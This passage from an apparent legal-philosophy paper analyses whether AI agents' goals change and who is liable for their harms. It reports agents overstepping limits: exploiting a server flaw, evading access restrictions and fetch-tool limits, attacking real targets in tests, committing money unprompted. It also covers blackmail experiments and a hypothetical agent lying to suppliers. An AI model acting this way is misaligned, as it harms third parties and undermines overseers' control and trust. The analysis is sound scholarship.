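Real incidents provide less evidence of changed goals than the experiments do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude's actions on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its page-fetching tool. Some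 of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

An agent that gets past a limit to fetch a page seems to be pursuing an old goal by new means. Its task called for some information, and it got that information in a way its operators did not want. The fitness-class booking followed the same pattern. *Acting with AI* recounts a similar case, in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent, still trying to get him into Davos, agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship.

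The test for whether a mouse wants the cheese or just likes the right-hand square can also show whether an agent has a new goal or only a new means to an old one. If someone gave the agent the data, it would keep trying to get past the restriction only if it had come to want access for its own sake. In February 2026, a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. Of the reported cases, this may be the closest to a changed goal, but the attack could also have been a crude attempt to get the code accepted. It would help to know whether the agent would still have published the attack if the maintainer had accepted the code before then.

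Anthropic ran tests of this kind on the break-ins by restarting the models partway through and altering the evidence they saw. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking as the signs that it was on the real internet became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found that the models pursued their assigned task recklessly and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, but it found no goal beyond that task in any of the incidents.

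The same investigation shows the risk of inferring a model's beliefs from what it says. Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later regretted basing such a strong claim on what Claude said it believed. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but its actions were consistent with knowing that it was not.

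Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the British government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Since about a fifth of the separate runs went wrong in a similar way, this recklessness is more likely a disposition that the model acquired in training and showed in use than a new goal it developed separately in each of the nine runs.

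Earlier experiments in which Claude resorted to blackmail have a similar explanation. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traces this behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. On Anthropic's account, the model absorbed this disposition before deployment, though someone who knew only its instructions would have thought it had acquired a new goal.

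The evidence therefore gives step 3 uneven support. An agent's behaviour can come to be directed at something different during use, and the trading and coding experiments show some of the conditions under which this happens. But in most of the serious incidents, agents pursued their assigned tasks in ways that nobody wanted. These incidents are good evidence that we can't tell from an agent's design what it will do, but weak evidence that its goals change. Most also occurred in security tests with some safeguards switched off, so we can learn little from them about how often either happens in ordinary use.

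### Does useful goal talk depend on change?

Even if agents' goals changed every day, this would not explain why it is useful to ascribe goals to them. Someone who turns a thermostat from 19 to 22 degrees changes its goal in McCarthy's sense, but describing the thermostat as wanting a warmer room is no more useful than before, because the new setting is on the dial. The same is true when nobody resets the goal. If the dial slips by itself, the thermostat is broken, and we can understand what it is doing by looking at the dial. Several of the explanations for the expensive ticket also involve somebody resetting the agent, so its goal did not necessarily change by itself.

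Describing a system as having goals also doesn't require those goals to change. A chess program tries to win for as long as it is installed, and its opponent still does best by asking what it wants. Changes can even make goals harder to ascribe. Orseau and colleagues succeeded in ascribing goals to a triangle only because its goals rarely changed.

The argument can be repaired by separating whether goal talk is useful from which goal to ascribe. Flexible pursuit of an outcome makes goal talk useful, as with the delivery robot's new routes or the adaptation that the causal criterion tests for. A change in the agent's goal matters to the second question. An observer can learn the goal from the developer's or user's specification until the goal changes, after which recent behaviour is a better guide.

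The Bayesian method shows how quickly an observer can conclude that an agent's goal has changed. Suppose the travel manager puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 that the booking agent still wants the cheapest ticket rather than a direct train. When the cheapest train is not direct, an agent that wants direct trains buys a direct one with a probability of 0.9, and an agent that wants the cheapest ticket does so with a probability of 0.1. Each direct train the agent buys on such a trip therefore multiplies the odds of the new goal by nine. After three of these purchases the original goal is still slightly more likely, but after four the odds are 6,561 to 1,000 in favour of the new one. The manager, who sees every booking, could reach that point within a week, but an employee who travels twice a year might never reach it.

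Sometimes an agent drifts in a way that leaves it with no identifiable goal. In the longest of the trading runs that began with GPT-4o mini's history, several newer models correctly put their new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the environmental stocks they already held. Neither a profit goal nor an environmental goal describes that behaviour well, and an observer would do better to learn the pattern of mistakes.

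A specification can also be a poor guide to what an agent pursues when the agent's goal has not changed. This happened with Mythos 5 because of how training had shaped the model, and with Qwen3-235B because the model kept its old goal after the researchers rewrote the instructions. So the repaired step should be that AI agents pursue outcomes flexibly, and that what they pursue can differ from what anyone specified. Change after deployment is one source of that difference. When the difference arose still matters for responsibility, because a disposition left by training was there when the developer released the model, whereas a rule lost in a summary was lost after release, and product liability law may treat later changes differently.

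In this form, step 3 still distinguishes an AI agent from a ladder, which pursues nothing. It also explains why a chess program causes no dispute about responsibility, even though it clearly has a goal. Its goal is the one its programmers gave it, and the rules of chess limit how it can pursue that goal.

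## Product liability for ladders and for AI agents

Step 4 of the ladder argument contrasts AI agents with ladders, whose makers answer for defects and whose users answer for careless use. American law divides defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design. A design defect is a danger in the design that the maker could reasonably have reduced. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings. Courts ask whether the defect existed at the time of sale or distribution, so a sound ladder does not become defective because it later rots.

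### Three ladder accidents

Suppose a rung breaks under someone who is climbing normally. If the rung was already cracked when the ladder left the factory, the ladder has a manufacturing defect, and the maker is liable even if it took every possible care. If the crack formed over ten winters outdoors, the maker is probably not liable. The two sides will argue about when the rung cracked, and an engineer may be able to tell from the dirt and corrosion in the break.

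Another user sets a ladder on ice, and it slides away. A ladder leaning at 75 degrees with nobody on it needs a coefficient of friction of at least 0.13, and ice may offer less. The user chose the spot and the danger was obvious, so the loss normally stays with the user. The user could still argue that the maker should have fitted spikes. Most American courts would then weigh the risks of the design against its benefits, as Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. A common way to do this is the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge, which makes it unreasonable to leave out a precaution if

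B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the resulting loss. Suppose spikes cost 4 dollars per ladder and would prevent one accident per 10,000 ladders, with an average loss of 30,000 dollars. P × L is then 3 dollars, which is less than B, so the maker could reasonably leave the spikes out. If the spikes would prevent one accident per 5,000 ladders, P × L is 6 dollars, and the maker should have fitted them.

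A third owner saws a ladder in half to fit it into a van and later bolts the halves together. If the joint gives way, the maker is not liable, because American product liability law requires that the product was unaltered when it caused the damage. But the maker is still liable if the joint holds and a rung that was cracked at the factory breaks.

Suppose a family asks an AI agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes the only copies of twenty years of photographs. Training may have left the agent with a tendency to delete the largest files, which is like a ladder that left the factory cracked. The family may have given it a careless instruction, which is more like setting a ladder on ice. Or the agent may have lost the family's rule about photographs during months of use, which doesn't closely match any of the three ladder cases.

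### Matthias's responsibility gap

In 2004, Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines which learn in use break the traditional division of responsibility between maker and user. Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. A maker hands control to the user by specifying how the machine will behave, usually in an operating manual. For simple products, common knowledge replaces the manual. Someone who burns down the house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to do that.

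Matthias then imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. The vehicle falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on information it had gathered on Mars. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a child.

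Matthias concluded that in such cases nobody has enough control to be responsible. Machines that learn by trial and error have to make some mistakes, so a mistake does not show that anyone built the machine badly. Society must either stop using these machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

Most of today's agents do not learn in quite this sense, because their weights stay fixed in use. But an agent that saves notes and acts on them later is a lot like the Mars vehicle. The principle about control is the weaker part of the argument. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, yet the law often makes people pay for things they could not control, as when the ladder maker has to pay for a crack that its best inspection missed.

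Matthias also conceded, in a footnote about lifts that learn, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of their dangers. Similar reasoning applies to the robot dog. Its maker chose to sell families with children a machine that could change its own gait, and people can criticise that choice without showing that the maker foresaw that it would gallop.

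### Is an AI agent a product?

The strict rule about the cracked rung applies only to products. American courts traditionally counted only physical things as products, and judged services, such as a doctor's or an accountant's, by whether the provider had taken reasonable care. An agent that a developer runs on its own computers and rents out by the month looks more like a service. Herbosch still expects courts to treat agents as products, because the reasons for product liability apply to them: the maker creates the risk and profits from it, and victims would struggle to trace the fault. Sharkey would stop asking whether something is physical and ask instead whether it exposes society to grave and widespread harm.

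The best-known American ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued the company after her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbot characters, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned alleged defects, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in its conversations. This early ruling by a trial court did not decide whether the app was defective, and other courts need not follow it. If they do, an agent's actions should count as product behaviour more easily than a chatbot's words, since an action such as deleting a file does not express an idea.

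The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles that software is a product, whether people store it on a device or use it through the cloud, and that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A company that puts its own name on someone else's agent also counts as a manufacturer, so a deployer can easily become one. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and member states have until that date to write them into national law. Products sold earlier remain under the 1985 directive.

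### What counts as the defect

A harmful mistake does not prove that an agent is defective, just as a fall does not prove that a ladder is.

The family that lost its photographs would do best to claim a manufacturing defect, because then it would not have to prove that the developer was careless. But a manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, which is hard to identify in a model because nobody designs its weights one by one. Herbosch suggests that bad training data could count as a manufacturing defect if the product is only the finished model, since the data would then resemble the metal that goes into a ladder. If the product also includes the training process, the data are part of the design. Herbosch would classify bad data, and perhaps inadequate training in general, as manufacturing defects, but admits there is no established case law on this.

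Another difficulty with the proposal is that an engineer can identify a cracked rung by comparing it with sound ladders from the same factory, but copies of a model can't be compared in this way because they all share the same weights. If training has made one copy reckless, it has made all of them reckless, which looks more like a design fault than a manufacturing defect.

To prove a design defect, the family would normally have to point to a safer alternative, such as an agent that asks before it deletes anything permanently. Suppose answering the extra question takes 2 dollars' worth of each user's time a year, and each year the question would save one user in 1,000 from a loss of 5,000 dollars. P × L is then 5 dollars per user, which is more than 2 dollars, so the developer should have included the question. The great advantage of this claim is that the family does not need to know why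 the agent deleted the photographs, since the question would have protected them whether the agent had misread an instruction, lost a rule or begun to pursue a new goal.

Other design claims are harder to prove. Someone injured by a self-driving car may have to show that the developer should have anticipated and tested for that kind of crash, which is difficult because no developer can test for every crash. The problem is greater with AI agents because they have so many uses.

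A developer might also rely on warnings. In American law, an adequate warning can sometimes protect the maker of a product that cannot be made entirely safe. The maker usually has to warn the people who use or supervise the product, but not the bystanders it harms. The European Union's directive is stricter. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect, because courts ask how much safety the public at large is entitled to expect.

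### What the developer could foresee

Herbosch's main reply to arguments like Matthias's is that negligence law has only ever required people to be able to foresee the general category of harm, not the exact harm. Developers and users can both predict that an agent with permission to delete files will sometimes delete the wrong ones, even if they cannot predict which. Herbosch therefore treats relying on an agent like taking any other risk, and asks whether it was reasonable. The answer depends on whether the agent suits the task, how closely someone supervises it, and how well that person can check its reasons.

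Herbosch argues that developers should usually bear the loss, because they can prevent it most cheaply and can spread the cost through their prices. As users come to understand the risks, more of the responsibility should pass to them. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool despite knowing its error rate has less excuse than a passenger in a self-driving car, since nobody can weigh everything that might go wrong on the road.

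Even a well-trained agent makes mistakes, so a victim may be unable to prove that better training would have prevented a particular one. Herbosch proposes extending to AI agents an approach that courts have mostly limited to medicine, where they sometimes compensate patients for losing a chance of recovery. If an agent destroys property worth 10,000 dollars, and proper training would have had a 30 per cent chance of preventing this, the owner would receive 3,000 dollars. Herbosch also accepts that existing law too often leaves victims with the loss when a developer has behaved reasonably, and would like the law to be stricter with developers.

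The reply about foreseeability depends on AI systems being limited to specific tasks with obvious dangers, such as a wrong diagnosis or a car crash. Herbosch allows that the reply may fail for systems with more open-ended behaviour. An agent with a browser and a payment account is already quite open-ended, and few people would have foreseen that asking one for a place in a fitness class could lead to a break-in.

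But every published incident makes similar incidents easier to foresee. Anthropic has reported that Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, so no developer can now plausibly say that such behaviour was unimaginable.

Unpredictability can also be the defect. If a ladder's legs occasionally shortened by themselves, its maker would gain nothing by proving that nobody could have known when. Similarly, the recitals that explain the aims of the European Union's directive hold manufacturers liable for harmful behaviour if they designed the product so that it could develop unexpected behaviour. This reverses Matthias's argument, because the maker's inability to predict the machine becomes a reason for holding the maker liable.

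The binding articles are more limited. Courts must take into account how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, but a manufacturer has a defence if even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Member states may restrict or remove that defence. In any case, a developer whose own tests have shown that an agent behaves erratically should find the defence hard to use, because it has already found the defect, even if it can't predict what the agent will do next.

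### Changes after the sale

Suppose the family's agent worked safely for six months and became dangerous only because of the notes it had saved. An American developer could argue that the defect arose after the sale, like the crack in the rung in the garden. The family could answer that the defect was there from the start, because the agent's notes could always override its rules. Herbosch warns that training after the sale can make it difficult or impossible to prove that a defect existed when the buyer took control. Saved notes could cause the same difficulty.

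Even in American law, some of a maker's duties continue after the sale. A seller may have to warn customers about a substantial danger that it discovers later, or should have discovered. Drug companies have to watch for new side effects and revise their labels. Sharkey argues that AI developers likewise cannot test a model before release, write up the results and then ignore what happens when people use it.

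Sharkey also relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held that the maker of a bare-metal turbine could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that someone else added. Sharkey compares the turbine to an image generator and the asbestos to child abuse material that people later use to train it further. The comparison is imperfect because the Court was applying maritime law to equipment that needed such parts to work, whereas an image generator works without abuse material. *DeVries* is closer to the case of an agent whose developer expects customers to connect their own tools, since the agent can do little without them.

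For an agent that runs on the developer's computers, a warning is a rather weak remedy, because the developer could often repair the agent for everyone. The European Union's directive takes account of this by treating a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, either itself or through someone else. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if the defect comes from software within its control, including machine-learning algorithms, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The developer of the family's agent would then find it hard to blame six months of notes, at least if the developer's own software had written and managed them.

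The directive creates no general duty to provide updates, and a manufacturer does not have to pay for damage that occurred because the owner failed to install one. A developer that could have repaired a dangerous fault but did not is much more likely to be liable.

If continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the recitals treat the result as a new product that enters the market when the change occurs. The usual ten-year limit on claims then starts again. By the same reasoning, the new rules could apply to an agent first sold in 2025 if it receives a major update in 2027.

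Liability may therefore depend on how the developer supplies the agent. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of it while customers use it. If the developer sells the same model as a download and cannot update the copies, its control may end when the customer receives the file.

### Who altered the agent?

Sawing through a ladder is plainly an alteration. Giving an agent an instruction is ordinary use, even though it changes what the agent does. Adding tools, editing its saved notes and training it further are harder to classify.

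In Europe, product safety rules may define which modifications are substantial. Where they do not, the European Union's directive counts a modification as substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. A business that makes such a change outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies the product to others, is liable as a manufacturer. A hire shop that sawed and rejoined its ladders would be liable in this way. The family would not be, even if it told the agent to delete every large file, because the developer of a general-purpose agent has to expect such instructions and cannot later claim that the uses it advertised were unforeseen.

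Mukherjee and Chang doubt that anyone can reliably determine who changed an adaptive agent. They imagine a contract-drafting agent that gradually takes on financial forecasting as its user gives it new work, and then makes a serious mistake. The developer objects that the agent was never meant for forecasting, and the user replies that it had shown it could do the job. In another example, a company's hiring agent starts to mark down applicants from historically marginalised groups. The cause might be the training data, the company's settings or the agent's own adaptation, and a court may be unable to tell which. The company benefits from the agent's work but can blame the agent's independence for the harm. Mukherjee and Chang call this a systemic responsibility gap.

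Tracing the cause is difficult but often possible. Chen put a missing rule back and so showed that lost text had been making an agent break its rules. Anthropic tested its models by restarting them partway through an incident, with the evidence altered. Expert witnesses could run similar tests if they had complete logs and the same version of the model, though a developer may have kept neither. Sometimes there is no single cause, as when comments in a program brought out a preference that GPT-5 mini had apparently acquired in training.

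Under the European rules, the maker of an agent and the maker of a defective language model inside it can each owe the victim full compensation, and they can settle their shares between themselves afterwards. If a defective agent follows a malicious instruction on a web page, its developer cannot deduct the attacker's share from the compensation. Only the victim's own fault, or that of someone for whom the victim is responsible, can reduce the payment.

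The rules also make claims easier to prove. A court can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses or failed to equip the product with the logs that the law requires. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its connection with the damage, is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The rules would help the family with its photographs, but not Mukherjee and Chang's job applicants, because the directive does not cover discrimination by itself. The applicants would have to rely on discrimination law, under which an American employer can be liable for the unjustified effects of a hiring method even if nobody intended them.

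### Losses that product liability leaves out

The European Union's directive compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction of data that they do not use for work. The family could claim the cost of recovering its photographs, though it would probably get nothing if it had a free backup. National law determines whether it could also claim for their sentimental value. The directive does not compensate companies, and neither it nor American product liability covers purely economic loss.

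Much of the harm agents do involves no injury or property damage. The company that paid 45 euros for a 29-euro journey lost only money, and so would Sebastian Heyneman if he had to pay for the Davos sponsorship his agent agreed to. The gym member lost only a place in a class. Ladders seldom raise this problem, because a ladder that fails usually hurts someone or breaks something. An agent can spend money, make promises and send messages, and people who suffer losses as a result have to turn to other areas of law, such as contract and negligence. There it may matter much more whose instructions the agent was following and what it was trying to achieve.

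## Developer or user: liability rules with and without ascribed intentions

A shop uses an AI agent to buy its stock and tells it to cut costs. For five months the agent compares prices and negotiates by email. In the sixth month it starts falsely telling suppliers that a competitor has offered a lower price. One supplier believes this and takes 12 per cent off a 100,000-dollar order.

The supplier lost only money, 12,000 dollars, and American product liability law does not cover purely financial losses. If a human buyer had told the lie, the supplier could have sued for deceit, which does cover them. But deceit requires that someone knew the statement was false, or did not care whether it was true, and meant the other side to rely on it. The shop's manager never saw the emails, and the developer has never heard of the supplier. If anything meant to mislead, it was the agent, and legal scholars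 disagree about whether the law should count an agent's intention.

### Rules that leave the machine's mind out

Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, hold that today's AI agents do not have intentions in the way that humans do. If liability required an intention, people might escape it by leaving the work to a machine. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI by objective standards, which do not depend on what anyone was thinking. Under some of these standards, the law presumes that people intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, given what they knew. Others require reasonable care, or impose strict liability, under which even a careful defendant has to pay.

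Ayres and Balkin's main example is libel. An American public figure who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", which roughly means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Nobody can show that a language model had such a state of mind. Ayres and Balkin would not require such proof, because the rule exists to stop the fear of lawsuits from discouraging public debate, and a program has no such fear. They compare a model that invents a criminal accusation to a badly designed product, and want to give each company in the chain of production a reason to reduce the risk, for instance by installing filters. On copyright, they would ask whether an AI company had taken enough reasonable steps against infringement, and would treat its practices as fair use if it had.

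The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, drafted the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) as a model bill for American states. It covers general-purpose AI models that could cause death, serious injury or similarly grave harm if they ran without meaningful human control. The bill would treat such a model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. Defendants could not argue that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design, or that it had intelligence, understanding or intent. California already has a narrower law, AB 316. *Acting with AI* explains that this law prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a complete defence.

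Under the model bill, a developer could not avoid liability by proving that its agent had acquired a new goal after release. That would block one route to step 4 of the ladder argument. But the victim would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm. One factor the court would consider is whether a person could in practice have understood, directed and overruled the model, so a stop button that nobody could press in time would not be enough to protect the developer.

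The bill also makes it hard for a developer to blame harm on its customers' changes. Giving the model instructions, connecting it to a store of documents and routine further training do not count as substantial alterations. The developer remains the manufacturer unless it proves that someone else changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change caused the harm.

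Users can still be liable, because the bill's definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses a model, even for their own purposes. Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the full amount from any of them, as under the European rules. If a court holds a developer 70 per cent and a shop 30 per cent responsible for a loss of 50,000 dollars, the victim can take all 50,000 from the developer, which can then try to recover 15,000 from the shop. The court sets the shares by considering how much each party contributed to the harm and the defect, what it knew about the model's behaviour, and how closely its actions were connected to the harm. A developer could not use a contract to make its customers pay its share.

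Even so, the bill might not help the supplier. It does not define harm, so a state's usual rule against product liability claims for purely economic loss would presumably still apply.

Two other bills set liability rules without ascribing intentions to the AI, but they disagree about when developers should be liable. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in the version its sponsor introduced in February, would protect developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published certain safety documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harms, treating their work as an ultra-hazardous activity. If a careful developer had published the required documents and its model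 still caused a catastrophe, it would be liable under the second bill but not the first.

### Treating an agent's conduct as intended

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law relies little on minds, which people overlook when they dismiss machine intentions because machines lack minds. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes that require intent. American statutes on electronic contracts recognise agreements that software makes without human review, and the intention comes from the decision to use the software for that purpose.

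Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility. In contract law it helps decide which promises are binding, and in criminal law it helps grade blame. A court could therefore treat an agent's conduct as intentional for one purpose and not for another, using a set of factors they propose. They also report evidence from two experiments that agents kept to a goal through a series of failures and invented negotiating strategies that nobody had programmed. Responsibility would still fall on an agent's human principals, the people or organisations it acts for, and the agent would not become a legal person.

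Ayres and Balkin would also let the law presume intentions, but they start from what a person could foresee. If the shop had no reason to expect lies, they would presume no intention to deceive. A court that starts from the agent's conduct instead could treat the false email as a deliberate lie and attribute it to the shop, even though the manager knew nothing about it.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan considers a case much like the shop's, in which a model defrauds someone to keep its user's online business profitable. In Ramakrishnan's view, an agent can have an intention in the relevant sense if it can pursue ends in service of its goals, whether or not it is conscious. But under present negligence law, the victim would have no claim against a careless developer.

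An old rule about economic loss is an obstacle to holding developers liable when their agents defraud strangers. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on an audit report that accountants had prepared carelessly. The lender could not recover the loss because the accountants had no duty to protect it from purely economic harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts making intelligent-sounding remarks about the markets. A listener who buys shares on the parrot's advice cannot sue the trader, even if the trader should have expected this to happen. The present rule treats a developer whose agent defrauds strangers the same way as the parrot's owner, though most people would see a great difference between them.

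Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a new duty on developers to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong such as deceit) if a comparable human did it. The duty is narrow because a general duty to prevent economic loss would cover far too much. Even a duty not to enable fraud would let victims sue a programming teacher whose former pupil became a fraudster.

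A developer has a closer connection to the fraud than the teacher, because it made the agent and its dispositions. Ramakrishnan also relies on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that there was a special risk of fraud. AI developers have similar warnings, since researchers have observed models deceiving people in tests. Many developers have also promised governments that they will guard against this.

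A duty is of little use to a victim who cannot prove that the developer broke it. Few people outside the AI companies could explain to a jury what went wrong in training, and many of those who could used to work for the companies or need their permission to study the models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine for negligence. If a model did something that would be a serious wrong for a human, that would be enough evidence of carelessness for a jury to hear the case, though the jury would not have to find for the victim. Courts in many states already treat obvious product malfunctions similarly. If the rung of a new ladder snaps the first time someone stands on it, the buyer may not need an engineer to testify that it was defective.

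A seemingly simpler rule would make users and developers liable for an agent's wrongs as employers are for those of their employees. Ramakrishnan accepts that this would help some victims of fraud, but points out that employers are liable only for what employees do within the scope of their work. If an agent sent to buy party supplies defrauded a stranger in an unrelated conversation, its user would probably not be liable, whereas the purchasing agent's lies are much closer to its job.

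When the wrong is carelessness, a court might compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors, but if nearly all of them use the model, its error rate will look normal however bad it is. A court can also go wrong by examining the agent's conduct instead of the developer's. Ramakrishnan describes a model that identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible because its developer connected it to an unreliable database. The model may have had every reason to trust the database, but that would not excuse the developer.

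### Means, ends and the user's plan

*Acting with AI* looks more closely at what the user authorised. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who understands intentions as parts of plans that people adopt and fill in. When two people act together, their plans fit together and each responds to the other. AI agents do not share plans in this full sense, but users often treat them as though they do, and harm can result when the agent departs from the plan the user has in mind. The paper distinguishes three kinds of interaction.

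In tool use, a person controls each step and ordinary product liability applies. In collaborative planning, either the person sets the aim and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it. People who follow the agent's advice have to check it. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) failed to do this and filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the user's aim with one that nobody gave it.

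When the user sets only the aim, the legal model is the independent contractor. Someone who hires a roofer and leaves the method to the roofer is generally not liable if the roofer works carelessly. Likewise, a user would generally not be liable for harmful means that the user neither controlled nor knowingly approved. Responsibility would pass to the developer or deployer that gave the agent wide powers. The model for drift is what lawyers call a frolic, in which an employee abandons the job for private purposes. The employer is not liable for a frolic, so the user would not be liable for drift. The developer would be strictly liable for designing an agent that could drift without checking back with the user.

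To decide which category applies, a court would read the agent's log and ask four questions. Did a person set an aim? Do the recorded subgoals and actions link the harmful step to that aim as a way of achieving it? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did the agent do something high-risk, such as affecting outsiders, without asking for confirmation? A harmful, unauthorised step still counts as collaborative planning if the log links it to the user's aim. The Davos sponsorship is an example, because the agent agreed to it as a way of getting Sebastian Heyneman into the event, which he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

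The comparison with contractors is weak because the victim of a dishonest contractor can sue the contractor, but nobody can sue an agent. Giving the user the same protection as someone who hires a contractor therefore leaves the victim with one fewer defendant. *Acting with AI* makes the developer liable instead, but for drift it relies on product liability, which would not cover the supplier's 12,000 dollars, whereas Ramakrishnan's duty of care would.

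### Duties and penalties for the AI itself

O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, notes that the law currently imposes duties only on persons, so an AI agent, like a cow, has none. One solution is a fiction in which "the agent broke the law" would mean "a human who did this would have broken the law". People already call the King of England's actions lawful or unlawful in a similar way, even though he may be immune from prosecution. The other solution is to impose actual duties on AI agents, which could be done without giving them rights.

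O'Keefe thinks actual duties are preferable in some cases, mainly because agents may soon act in ways that no human can. They might copy themselves, deal with hundreds of people at once or erase their own memories, and a jury would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. The fiction also fails for laws written only for AI, since no human could break them. Neither problem arises with the purchasing agent. Human buyers also invent rival offers, so a jury can easily make the comparison.

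Giving AI agents actual duties could also make it easier to hold people liable. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort, and an agent with no duties cannot commit one. To treat the shop as the purchasing agent's employer, a court would first need to find, or pretend, that the agent had wronged the supplier.

*How to Count AIs* proposes a way to make such duties enforceable. An algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", would be a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public register would list its owners, and each of its actions would carry a digital certificate that investigators could trace to the owners. The AI in charge could give other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to 100 dollars, but whatever they did with the certificate would count as the company's act.

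The case for A-corps begins with the fact that users cannot check every decision an agent makes without losing the benefit of delegating. If a Walmart employee commits murder, the law may hold Walmart liable, but it also holds the employee liable, because the employee can prevent the crime by not committing it. Similarly, an agent that adapts to costs would have a reason to avoid causing harm if a court could take money it needed for its goals.

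That reasoning works only if the penalty affects whatever has the goal. *How to Count AIs* gives the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, in which everyone always blames Anna. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. With agents that copy themselves and work in changing groups, courts could easily punish the wrong one. The paper predicts that A-corps would solve this without outside help, because an AI that shared control with others whose goals differed would risk losing the company's money, and companies that let this happen would eventually run out of it. No market of A-corps exists yet, so this prediction is untested.

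Deterrence also depends on how much the company owns. Suppose the purchasing agent ran an A-corp and could save 10,000 dollars by lying, with a 20 per cent chance that a supplier would find out and win in court. If the agent cared only about money, the judgment would have to exceed 50,000 dollars to deter it, since 20 per cent of 50,000 is 10,000. If the A-corp owned just 30,000 dollars, its expected loss would be at most 6,000, so lying would still be profitable.

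In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) discuss agents that have no identifiable owner. An agent might earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner's death. If it then caused harm, there might be nobody to sue. Maritime law solved a similar problem with ships whose owners were far away or hidden behind shell companies by letting people sue the ship. If the owners do not appear, the court can have the ship sold to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's capital or "arrest" its core software. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can divide up, so an agent could face penalties without gaining a right to vote.

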